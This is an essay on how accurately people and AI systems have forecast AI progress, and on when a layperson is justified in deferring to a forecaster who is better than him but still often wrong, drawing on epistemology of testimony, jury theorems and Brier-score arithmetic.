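Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's forecast for the end of the year was already too low, and the other two groups' forecasts could soon be too low as well. The three groups' forecasts were close on this question, so it gives little support to the idea that experts are far ahead of the public on AI. The groups disagree much more about when AI will reach eight hours, so that question should distinguish them better.

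### Forecasts that came close

Some people did forecast AI well. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, helped analyze the results. In the table, "start" is the latest figure available to respondents when the survey began or soon after.

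| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
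| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the median forecasts for the five tests, those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was very far off. All five were closer to the result than a forecast of "no change" would have been. This is an easier standard than the one individuals failed to meet in the 2022 tournament, because a group's median usually does better than a typical member. But these forecasts show that forecasters can beat "no change" when things are changing fast.

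Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five tests, 81% of these ranges contained it, so on this measure the respondents were well calibrated. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the result.

The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI says the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Combining the two sets of forecasts partly cancelled their errors.

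The respondents were less successful at predicting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

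It's also unclear whether these people count as experts. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their success on the tests may show that they understood AI better than others did, or only that they expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, which is weak evidence that their success wasn't just lucky optimism.

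### Where "everyone does poorly" is true

The next table shows how the groups did by each standard. The entries for company leaders rest on Todd's informal comparison.

| Forecasters and questions | Compared with the public | Compared with simple rules | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament participants, all 38 questions | Far ahead | Individuals didn't beat "no change" or the trend | Too low on AI, too high on climate technology |
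| Tournament participants, four AI results | No separate score | Ahead of "no change" | Much too slow, superforecasters most of all |
| AI researchers, major mathematics problem | Not compared | Not compared | Nearly 30 years late, if the 2026 solution holds up |
| Panel experts, programming test | Not compared | Ahead of "no change" | Expected the score four to five years late |
| 2025 survey respondents, five AI tests | Not compared | Ahead of "no change" on all five | Close on most |
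| 2025 survey respondents, revenue | Not compared | Ahead of "no change" | About half the true figure |
| 2025 survey respondents, public concern | Not compared | Behind "no change" | About three times too high |
| AI company leaders, recent progress | Ahead | Not compared | Slightly too fast |

Almost everyone has done poorly at predicting how fast AI would improve over several years, and at predicting the revenue of AI companies even one year ahead. Forecasters have done better on some other questions. The 2025 survey's forecasts for tests one year ahead were mostly good. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

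The tournament's result about simple rules also doesn't fully carry over to AI. Predicting "no change" did well across all 38 questions, but on the AI questions it must have done worse than the forecasters, who expected some progress, though less than occurred. Extending a trend is a stronger alternative, but a person has to choose which trend to extend. The faster trend since 2024 turned out to be the right one, but Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would last, and that many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between it and the older, slower trend.

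Rules that extrapolate a trend could fail on revenue too. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected revenue to double or triple in a year. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. So no one has shown that AI forecasters do worse than a rule someone could have chosen in advance.

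Nearly all of the large errors were underestimates. Forecasters who consistently expect too little may still be good at telling which developments will come sooner. A listener who knows about the bias can also try to correct for it, which would be harder if the errors went randomly in both directions.

### Short-range records and long-run risks

Listening to whoever has been most accurate so far may not settle questions about AI's more distant effects, such as whether it might cause a catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views about risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently see more danger, or less, than the least accurate quarter.

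The 2025 survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored slightly lower on the AI tests than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

For now, a layperson can't use these records to decide between a forecaster who thinks AI will probably be safe and one who thinks it will probably be disastrous. But the results don't show that all views about long-run risk are equally good. Participants in the tournament were close in ability, and 38 questions are too few to measure small differences well, so the tournament could have missed a real connection between accuracy and views about long-run risk.

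More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The answer will test how well both groups forecast eight years ahead, a much shorter period than forecasts to 2100 cover.

### AI systems as forecasters

People have struggled to forecast AI, but AI systems have become good at forecasting other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. ForecastBench includes questions about economic data, share prices and conflicts, as well as questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The top system, from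 the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on more recent questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also argues that the two kinds of question aren't clearly separated. For example, the institute counts "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" as a market question, though the answer can be looked up in a database. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the dispute, but its objection is reasonable because AI systems are especially good at looking up data, and market questions were supposed to test something else.

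Forecasters on market questions can also be compared with a simple rule that anyone can follow, which is to copy the market's current price as a probability. The forecasters can see this price too. *The Copier Line* examined 527 entries and found that 437 were significantly less accurate than the price, while the other 90 may have had no advantage over it. So AI systems can match superforecasters without either of them improving on the market price.

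Direct contests give similar results. In the summer of 2026, ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus competed with the ten best AI systems in the FutureEval series. The professionals won by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, they had won by about 20. Four of the professionals still individually beat every AI system. In the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first place (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

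The public has fallen behind AI systems much more clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the public's median forecast dropped from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd in about a year as AI systems overtook it. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized forecasting systems. So a chatbot's forecast about an election or an interest rate is now probably much better than a layperson's.

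This complicates any comparison with "most people". Superforecasters are as far ahead of the public as they ever were if we count only what people can work out for themselves. But a layperson deciding whether to consult a superforecaster could ask a chatbot instead, and on general questions the superforecaster's advantage over a layperson with a chatbot may be close to nothing.

Questions about AI itself may be an exception. Alexander says that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, just as the best human forecasters have, and that both gave the Millennium Prize problem the same low odds. A layperson who asks a chatbot how fast AI will improve may therefore get the same underestimate a superforecaster would give. Someone with a better record on AI in particular could still tell him something that neither of them would.

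## Whether being better than laypeople justifies believing what an expert says

A layperson who finds a forecaster with a better record than his own still has to decide whether to believe her. One argument that her better record is enough comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate if people are likely to do better at acting on the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by weighing those reasons themselves.

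Linda Zagzebski applies this idea to belief. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates two principles from her earlier book on the subject. The first principle permits me to treat another person's belief as authoritative if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what she believes than by trying to figure out the answer myself. The second is the same, except that the aim is a belief that will survive my own conscientious reflection.

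Both principles compare two ways of forming a belief, and neither sets a minimum. Anne Baril, reviewing the book, notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers as authorities. A bad thermometer may still be a better guide to the temperature than a person's skin. The layperson in the five-answer example satisfies the first principle because he can see that the best forecaster is right 40% of the time and that he himself is right 20% of the time. The second principle isn't obviously stricter. Lackey objects that a member of a white supremacist group could satisfy it, because he would reflect on the group's teachings using beliefs he got from the group.

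### Preemption

Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief preempts my own reasons, meaning it replaces them instead of being one more reason to weigh. Her example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He knows he is in a hurry and that tickets are expensive, but he doesn't weigh these facts against the law. Raz takes the same view of expert advice. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes him as saying that I must let the advice preempt my own assessment of the evidence, or else "I do not benefit from it".

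The main argument for preemption is that mixing in one's own opinion lowers accuracy. Suppose the layperson in the five-answer example first picks his own answer, then gives the forecaster's answer enough weight to switch to it in half of the cases where they disagree. If his guesses are unrelated to hers, he will get about 30 out of 100 questions right, compared with 20 on his own and 40 if he copied her every time.

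Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one flashes otherwise. Rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on only about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that the argument at most supports always accepting an authority's answer, which doesn't require preemption. The layperson could weigh all his reasons and give the forecaster's opinion so much weight that he always accepts it. He could do better by making an exception whenever he knows that she is wrong. If he has just read the published score of a new AI model, he shouldn't replace it with the score she predicted last month.

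Katherine Dormandy (2018), in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?*, adds that a layperson has no good reason to set aside evidence that supports the authority's answer. If the authority turns out to be a fraud, the layperson may still have enough evidence to keep the belief. She thinks contrary evidence does lose its force, but only when the other person is a genuine authority, meaning someone who is about as good a guide to the truth as one can usually find. A supervisor may know more than an advanced doctoral student without being an authority for the student in this sense. The student should then move toward the supervisor's opinion without simply adopting it.

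### The option of suspending judgment

Lackey and Dormandy object to Zagzebski's view of how we should use an authority's opinion. But when the best available person is usually wrong, it isn't clear that we should believe anything.

Raz's argument about accuracy originally concerned someone deciding whether to sell shares. If he makes no decision, he keeps the shares, just as if he had decided not to sell. He has only two options, so it makes sense to follow whoever chooses better. Someone deciding what to believe has a third option, which is to suspend judgment.

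Suppose a true belief is worth 1 point, a false belief costs 1 point, and suspending judgment scores 0. In the five-answer example, the average scores per question are:

- believing one's own guess: 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6
- believing the forecaster's answer: 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2
- suspending judgment: 0

The layperson does better to believe the forecaster than his own guess, but believing neither is best. Zagzebski's first principle leaves that third option out of its comparison.

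Zagzebski sees part of the problem. She admits that the principle isn't sufficient without qualifications, because the supposed authority may be "not very likely to get the truth either" (quoted in Keren, *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*). Keren complains that she doesn't say what else is needed.

Keren gives the example of ignorant Al, who is very likely to be wrong about a question if he relies on his own judgment, and slightly less likely, but still very likely, to be wrong if he relies on a student, sophomore Sue. Keren denies that Al is justified in believing Sue. If someone asked Al how he knew the answer, it would not help to say that his other methods were even worse. A person is normally justified in taking the best action available to him, but he may not be justified in believing the result of the least unreliable method available to him.

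Keren thinks that Al would need grounds for believing that Sue has good reasons for her belief. On this view, an authority passes on the support her own reasons give. This explains the forecaster's case well. If she knows her record, she shouldn't believe her own answers outright, since each is more likely to be false than true. A layperson who believes them on her word would be claiming a justification that the forecaster doesn't have.

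Keren also discusses suspending judgment, but as an argument against preemption, not specifically against believing unreliable experts. Keren argues that even when an expert is reliable, a layperson can make fewer mistakes than the expert by suspending judgment in some of the cases where they disagree, because the expert is more likely to be wrong in those cases.

Keren gives no figures, but Dormandy considers an authority who is right 70% of the time and a hearer who is right 60% of the time. If they answer 100 yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 42, both be wrong on 12, and disagree on 46. If the hearer always follows the authority, he gets 70 true beliefs and 30 false ones. If he suspends judgment whenever they disagree, he gets 42 true beliefs and 12 false ones, so he avoids 18 errors but gives up 28 truths. When a truth and an error count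 equally, he does better by always following her. Suspending judgment is better only if an error is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a truth is good. Keren is therefore right that preemption isn't always the best policy, but it can be the best one for someone willing to risk some errors.

In the five-answer example, a layperson who guesses blindly can't use this method. His guesses carry no information, so the forecaster is right 40% of the time whether they agree or not. But someone who follows AI closely and is right 36% of the time can benefit. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, he and the forecaster will agree on 24 questions out of 100, and their shared answer will be right 60% of the time, so he should not discard his own opinion just because hers is better.

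### How likely an answer must be

So far a false belief has cost as much as a true one is worth. More generally, let a true belief be worth 1 and a false one cost *c*. If an answer has probability *p* of being true, believing it scores on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is greater than 0, the score for suspending judgment, only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Cost of an error (*c*) | Chance of truth required | Believing one's own guess (20%) | Believing the forecaster (40%) |
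|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −5.0 |

The requirement of being right more often than wrong is therefore the special case where truth and error matter equally. If an error is half as bad as a truth is good, the forecaster meets the threshold and the layperson's own guess doesn't. A defender of the comparative conception could say that it is then reasonable to believe the forecaster, although she is usually wrong.

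But *c* probably cannot be less than 1 for outright belief. Someone who believes both a claim and its denial is sure to get one truth and one error, for a total of 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.5, he gains half a point, so he would do better to contradict himself on every question than to suspend judgment. Even if we forbid contradictions, believing "the answer is not C" would still be better than believing "the answer is C", since the former is true 60% of the time.

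Knowing that the answer is C is worth more than knowing that it isn't, because the first rules out four answers and the second rules out only one. This may explain why people like to have a specific answer. But a layperson who settles on C for this reason, while thinking that C is probably false, seems to be guessing rather than believing. Guessing is often sensible, and the forecaster's answer is the best guess he can make, but outright belief requires at least a 50% chance of being right, and her answer falls short of that.

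### Whether authority requires a threshold

These results seem to favor Grundmann, whose competence threshold is meant to ensure that a layperson who recognizes an expert is justified in deferring to her. But the formula creates a problem for him, because how reliable someone must be to be worth believing depends on how bad an error would be. Someone who is right 80% of the time is worth believing when *c* is 3 but not when *c* is 9. If Grundmann sets his threshold at 80%, a layperson who recognizes an expert won't always be justified in believing her. If he sets it high enough for every case, there may be very few experts in any field. Perhaps he could let the threshold vary with how bad an error would be, but then the same person would be an expert for one layperson and not for another, even if she surpassed both equally.

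In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defines an expert relative to a hearer, as someone more reliable than that hearer. The definition contains no threshold, but Grundmann adds one in a note, where he says that a philosophy student with a C average isn't an expert even relative to a student with a D average.

Grundmann's account of preemption shows where a threshold is needed and where it isn't. McMyler doubts that there can be preemptive reasons for belief, but Grundmann thinks they are easy to understand. Suppose Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that they are under red light. Fred can no longer use their appearance as evidence of their color. Grundmann thinks that an expert's opinion has a similar effect on a layperson's evidence. If the expert has already considered everything the layperson knows about the subject, and reasons better than he does,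 he has no good reason to trust his own reading of the evidence where it differs from hers.

On this account, an expert's opinion takes away the layperson's reason to rely on his own evidence and gives him a reason to believe her answer. The first effect requires only that she be better than he is, while the second requires her to be sufficiently competent. The forecaster with 40 right answers may meet only the first requirement. If so, a layperson who had worked out his own prediction would have to give it up without being justified in believing hers, so he should suspend judgment.

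Preemption of this kind is plausible for the blind guesser, but less so for the person who follows AI closely. If his judgment is independent of the forecaster's, it contains information that hers doesn't, as shown by their 60% success rate when they agree. Grundmann can answer that a real expert has already taken the other person's evidence into account. That may often be true of a physicist talking to a member of the public, but it's harder to believe in a field where everyone, including the best forecaster, overlooks a great deal.

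### Experts as advisers

Lackey rejects the link between expertise and authority altogether. She thinks we should always treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with the rest of what we know. In a trial, for example, both sides may call expert witnesses. The jurors listen to all of them and reach their own verdict, which they couldn't do if each witness's opinion replaced the jurors' own reasons. Similarly, a hospital's ethics consultant helps doctors think through the options and seldom tells them what to do.

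Reliability matters in an adviser, but so do other qualities. Lackey says someone who is wholly unreliable about both the main questions in a field and the evidence bearing on them is no expert, however well she presents her case. But a good adviser also explains her reasons, answers questions and responds to the hearer's particular concerns. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer solely on the word of a competent colleague. Matilda may know the diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it as an expert.

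This model suits a merely comparative expert. The forecaster in the five-answer example can tell a layperson which answers she considered, what evidence bears on them and which developments would change her mind. Much of this may be true and useful even if her final answer is wrong. The layperson can consult her without deciding whether she is reliable enough to believe.

However, the layperson may not know enough to weigh what she tells him. Lackey answers that he can still have evidence about the expert herself, such as her past success. That is reasonable, but it makes reliability more important than the adviser model implies. If he can't judge the forecaster's arguments, her record is most of his evidence, and given that record, her answer is probably wrong.

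Judging advisers by how well they explain things is also risky. Grundmann points out that laypeople often find true scientific theories counterintuitive, and that a quack may argue as well as a competent expert or better. A clear and patient explanation of why machines will do most jobs by 2035 could make a listener much more confident without making the forecast any more accurate. So advisers who are often wrong should give their success rate along with their reasons.

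### Majority verdicts

A layperson may be able to ask several forecasters, and a group can be far more reliable than its members. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved the best-known result of this kind. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the judges' errors are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

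For example, if 11 judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. But by the same theorem, if they are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more judges makes the majority even less accurate.

A group of forecasters can give reliable answers even if each of them is usually wrong. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, prove a more general result for questions with more than two possible answers. If each judge is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one, the right answer is the most likely to get the most votes, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as the group grows.

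The last column of the table uses one of List and Goodin's examples. Each judge picks the right answer 35% of the time, one wrong answer 20% of the time, and each of the other three 15% of the time.

| Number of judges | Two answers, each judge right 60% of the time | Two answers, each judge right 40% of the time | Five answers, each judge right 35% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 51% |
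| 51 | 93% | 7% | 88% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 97% |

So a layperson could be justified in believing what 101 forecasters collectively choose, even if he wouldn't be justified in believing any of them alone. Grundmann says that agreement indicates truth only if the people who agree are independent and each is sufficiently reliable. If "sufficiently reliable" means right more than half the time, this requirement is too strict for questions with several possible answers. A defender of the threshold conception could then say that the group is as reliable as an expert, although none of its members is.

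### Errors that judges share

Still, Grundmann is right to require independence, which is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that judges' errors can be correlated even if the judges never influence one another. They may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same methods or started from the same assumptions, and a secret ballot prevents none of these.

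Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair and may reasonably conclude that the person was there. An observer who knew the truth and saw the first ten jurors get it wrong would expect the eleventh to get it wrong too. Consulting more jurors makes the majority more likely to interpret the evidence correctly, but it doesn't improve the evidence. In their model, the chance of a correct majority therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading as the jury grows. If the evidence points to the truth in 70% of cases, even an enormous jury will be right in only about 70%.

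A group can even do worse than its members. Suppose half of all questions are easy, so each judge is right on 90% of them, and misleading evidence makes each judge right on only 30% of the rest. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall, as in the first column of the table. But the majority view in a group of 11 is right on nearly all the easy questions and about 8% of the misleading ones, or about 54% overall. With a very large group, this falls to 50%.

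Shared errors undermine List and Goodin's result in the same way. Suppose forecasters pick the right answer 40% of the time, but on some question 45% of them extend the same outdated trend and pick the same wrong answer. The more of them a layperson asks, the more likely he is to get the wrong answer if he goes with the most common one. The widespread underestimates of AI progress look like an error of this kind. Agreement between two people is also weaker evidence if they share sources. If the person who follows AI closely gets most of his views from the forecaster's newsletter, he can't expect to be right 60% of the time when they agree.

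A layperson usually can't tell how independent the forecasters in a group are from one another, but he can avoid guessing by checking the group's record as if it were a single forecaster's. If the most popular answer among 50 forecasters has been right on only 40 of the last 100 questions, he has no more reason to believe the group's next answer than he would to believe one person with the same record.

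## How much weight a better but unreliable forecaster should get in probabilities and decisions

A layperson who shouldn't believe a forecaster's answer can still raise his credence in it, and the Brier score shows by how much. In the five-answer example, suppose he knows nothing about the subject and starts with 20% on each answer, and the forecaster then picks C. The table gives his expected Brier score, summed over the five answers, if he divides the probability he doesn't give to C evenly among the other four. Lower scores are better.

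| Probability he gives to C | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 20% (he ignores her) | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.20 |

He does best by putting 40% on her answer, C, because that is her success rate. With 15% on each other answer, he scores 0.45 when she is right and 0.95 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.75. Moving only halfway, to 30%, gets him three-quarters of the improvement. Above 60%, he does worse than if he had ignored her, and trusting her completely is much worse than ignoring her. Her better record therefore justifies moving toward her answer, but not adopting it with certainty.

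The right weight also depends on how she states her opinion, even if she knows exactly as much either way. If she gives C a 40% probability and the other answers 15% each, he can copy her. If she says she is certain of C, he should give her opinion a weight of one-quarter and his own three-quarters, since a quarter of 100% plus three-quarters of his 20% is 40%.

### Matching an expert's probability

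Full deference has a simple formal condition when opinions are probabilities. My credence in a claim, given that the expert's credence in it is *x*, should be *x*:

P(claim | the expert's credence in the claim is *x*) = *x*.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga uses "expert" in a technical sense for anyone whose probabilities I adopt as my own. If I treat the local weather forecaster as an expert on rain and she says 60%, I say 60% too.

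This condition needs a change if I know something she doesn't. In Elga's example, the forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but I have been secretly seeding the clouds. I should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than copy her 5% or ignore her. Elga calls this treating her as a "guru". An employee who has seen an unpublished test score could treat an outside forecaster of AI the same way.

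A layperson can defer completely to a forecaster's probabilities if she is well calibrated and knows everything relevant that he knows. Calibration is a threshold, because it is an absolute standard, while the second condition is a comparison with him. Neither requires her to be right most of the time. If she gives each answer she picks a 40% probability and is right 40% of the time, he can match her probabilities exactly, although he shouldn't believe any of her answers.

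Even so, Elga thinks full deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, I would conclude that she was crazy rather than defer to her. I also shouldn't be certain that I can recognize a good adviser.

For partial deference, Elga proposes that I set aside my reasoning about the disputed question and ask how likely I would have thought I was to be right if we disagreed. Once we do disagree, that should be my credence that I'm right. Suppose the person who follows AI closely gets 36 questions right, and his errors are again independent of the forecaster's. When their answers differ, hers is right about 34% of the time, his about 28%, and each of the other three about 13%, so those should be his credences. He should favor her answer but still give his own more credence than any answer neither of them chose.

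The circumstances of a disagreement can change these figures. Elga discusses two friends who split a modest restaurant bill and calculate shares of $28 and $280. Even if they are usually equally good at arithmetic, the one who got $28 can be fairly confident that he is right, because he would have expected beforehand that if his friend gave an answer he found absurd, the friend would be wrong.

Without a special reason like this, he can't favor his own view. Elga points out that if I gave my own view extra weight in every disagreement with an equal, I would become confident that I had the better record without checking any results.

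Setting aside one's own reasoning is much harder when the disputed question is connected to many others. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann doesn't regard Beth as an equal on the subject, because she thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. People who disagree about whether AI will be disastrous may judge each other the same way. A forecaster's record on questions that already have answers provides an independent check, but no such record exists for questions about 2100. A layperson may therefore end up deferring only to people who already agree with him.

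### Letting someone else decide

Even when a forecaster is more accurate than a layperson, he may do better by adjusting her probabilities than by copying them. Suppose he gives 50% to every yes-or-no question, while she always says either 80% or 20%. The events she gives 80% happen 70% of the time, and those she gives 20% happen 30% of the time. Her average Brier score is 0.22 and his is 0.25, where lower is better. Copying her would bring his score down to 0.22, but saying 70% when she says 80% and 30% when she says 20% would bring it down to 0.21.

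Copying her could also cost him money. Suppose a ticket costs 75 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens. If he adopts her 80%, he buys the ticket and loses five cents on average, whereas he wouldn't buy it at his own 50%.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) base their account of deference on decisions like this. In their view, I defer to someone if, whatever decision I face, I would rather use her probabilities than my own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which says that if I learn that her estimate of any quantity is at least some number, my own estimate should then be at least that number, and likewise for "at most". The forecaster who says 80% fails this condition, because learning that her probability is at least 80% raises the layperson's only to 70%.

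Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as mine on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues count a very wide range of measures as reasonable, including some that depend mostly on whether an estimate falls on the right side of a particular threshold. They show that a better expected Brier score is not enough to guarantee Total Trust or weaker kinds of deference.

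One reason not to require exact matching is that an expert may doubt her own expertise. Suppose she is 70% sure that her way of reading the evidence is the right one. If I learn that it is, I become certain of it, so I can't also share her 70% confidence.

Some philosophers respond by asking me to adopt the probabilities the expert would have if she learned that her opinions were the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues object that this condition is too weak because, unlike Total Trust, it allows me to defer to an expert who always gives 80% to the wrong one of two possibilities. If she learned which opinions were the expert's, she could work out the truth, so I could satisfy the condition while knowing that her actual opinions would lose every bet.

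Matching may also be too strict a standard on a single question, even when the expert has no doubts about herself. *Local trust*, a blog post about the paper's ideas, describes a forecaster named Alice who always gives rain a probability of 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. When she says 75%, it rains 70% of the time, so I shouldn't match her. But it always rains when she says 100%, and it rains on exactly 75% of all the days when she says 75% or more.

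I would still let Alice decide whether to accept a bet on rain. If the bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%, she accepts it on all of those days and I gain on average. If the threshold is 80%, she accepts it only when she is certain. I do at least as well as I would with a fixed probability of my own, although I would do better if I could hear her forecast and correct it.

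A reply in the comments on the post describes an Alice who only ever gives a 60% or 40% chance of rain, and whose listener knows that it always rains when she says 60% and never when she says 40%. She is far too cautious, but her opinion is still better to bet on than a flat 50%. Underconfidence like hers only makes someone miss some good bets, whereas overconfidence can lead them into bets they should have refused.

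Forecasters of AI progress have mostly erred differently, by giving too little probability to fast progress. When such a forecaster gives a milestone at most a 10% chance, a listener who knows her record may reasonably put the chance higher. He then doesn't satisfy Total Trust and shouldn't let her decide whether to prepare for that milestone.

### Correcting a known bias

A listener can still use a biased forecast if they know roughly how large the bias is and correct for it. Todd, for example, reads AI company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months, on the assumption that their forecasts tend to be too early.

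The correction fails if the bias changes. Todd once treated a rise in a test score from 10% to 12% as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%, but when progress follows a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected this and another mistake, and forecast more accurately afterward. A listener who kept adjusting Todd's forecasts upward would have begun to overshoot. Todd also predicted that leading AI companies would have annualized revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, but now thinks this may be too high. If it is, adjusting it upward would make it less accurate.

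A correction can also fail by being applied too broadly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds one serious miss among the 2025 survey's five AI tests, Cybench, where the score rose by 47 percentage points instead of the expected 27. Suppose someone had concluded that forecasters expect too little progress and multiplied every predicted gain by 47/27, or about 1.74. The forecast for FrontierMath would have gone from 40%, which was almost exactly right, to 52%. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, already too high, would have gone slightly above 100%. The correction would have made the forecasts for all four other tests worse.

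Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because techniques that work in other fields seem to fail there, but adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. A few years of underestimates are weak evidence of a permanent bias, since they all come from one period of fast progress. If progress slowed, listeners would be used to correcting forecasts upward just when doing so would mislead them most. Leaders might also exaggerate more if they knew listeners were discounting their predictions. Todd's rule comes from predictions about the near future, so it doesn't justify stretching a ten-year prediction to ten to 30 years.

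### Averaging

A layperson who doesn't know which of several forecasters is best can average their probabilities. Suppose one gives an event 90% and another gives it 50%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.53 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. Averaging the forecasts improves on their average score by 0.04 either way.

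This happens because, under the Brier score, the average forecast always does better than a randomly picked forecaster would on average, unless all the forecasts are the same. The size of the advantage depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. But the average can do worse than the best forecaster. If a layperson averages the 40% of the forecaster in the five-answer example with his own uninformed 20%, he gets 30% and does worse than if he had copied her. A comparative ranking can therefore help in choosing whom to include in the average, even if nobody in the ranking is reliable.

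The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, which is roughly the gap between the middle of a group and its 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", which individuals had failed to do, but no evidence that it beat extrapolating trends.

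Like a majority vote, averaging can't remove an error that forecasters share. It also gives little guidance for decisions when estimates differ enormously, because the result depends heavily on the averaging method. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.1%. The ordinary average of these estimates is about 12.6%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.6%, or roughly one-eighth as much.

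### When doing nothing is also a choice

A person can suspend judgment about whether something will happen, but he often still has to decide whether to prepare for it. Suppose a small firm would lose $10,000 if a new AI system made one of its products obsolete within a year, and it could prevent the loss by redesigning the product now. An owner who puts off the decision is choosing not to redesign. A $1,500 redesign is worth paying for if the chance of the loss is above 15%, while a $5,000 redesign is worth it only if the chance is above 50%.

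Suppose the owner starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. A forecaster's warning then doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. That is enough to justify the $1,500 redesign but not the $5,000 one.

A forecaster's warning doubles the odds of an event if she is twice as likely to give it when the event is coming as when it isn't. For example, she might warn in 60% of cases where the event is coming and 30% of cases where it isn't. Over 100 such decisions, the event would be coming in 10, and she would warn in 6 of those and in 27 of the other 90. So 27 of her 33 warnings would be false alarms. The table shows the total cost of different policies.

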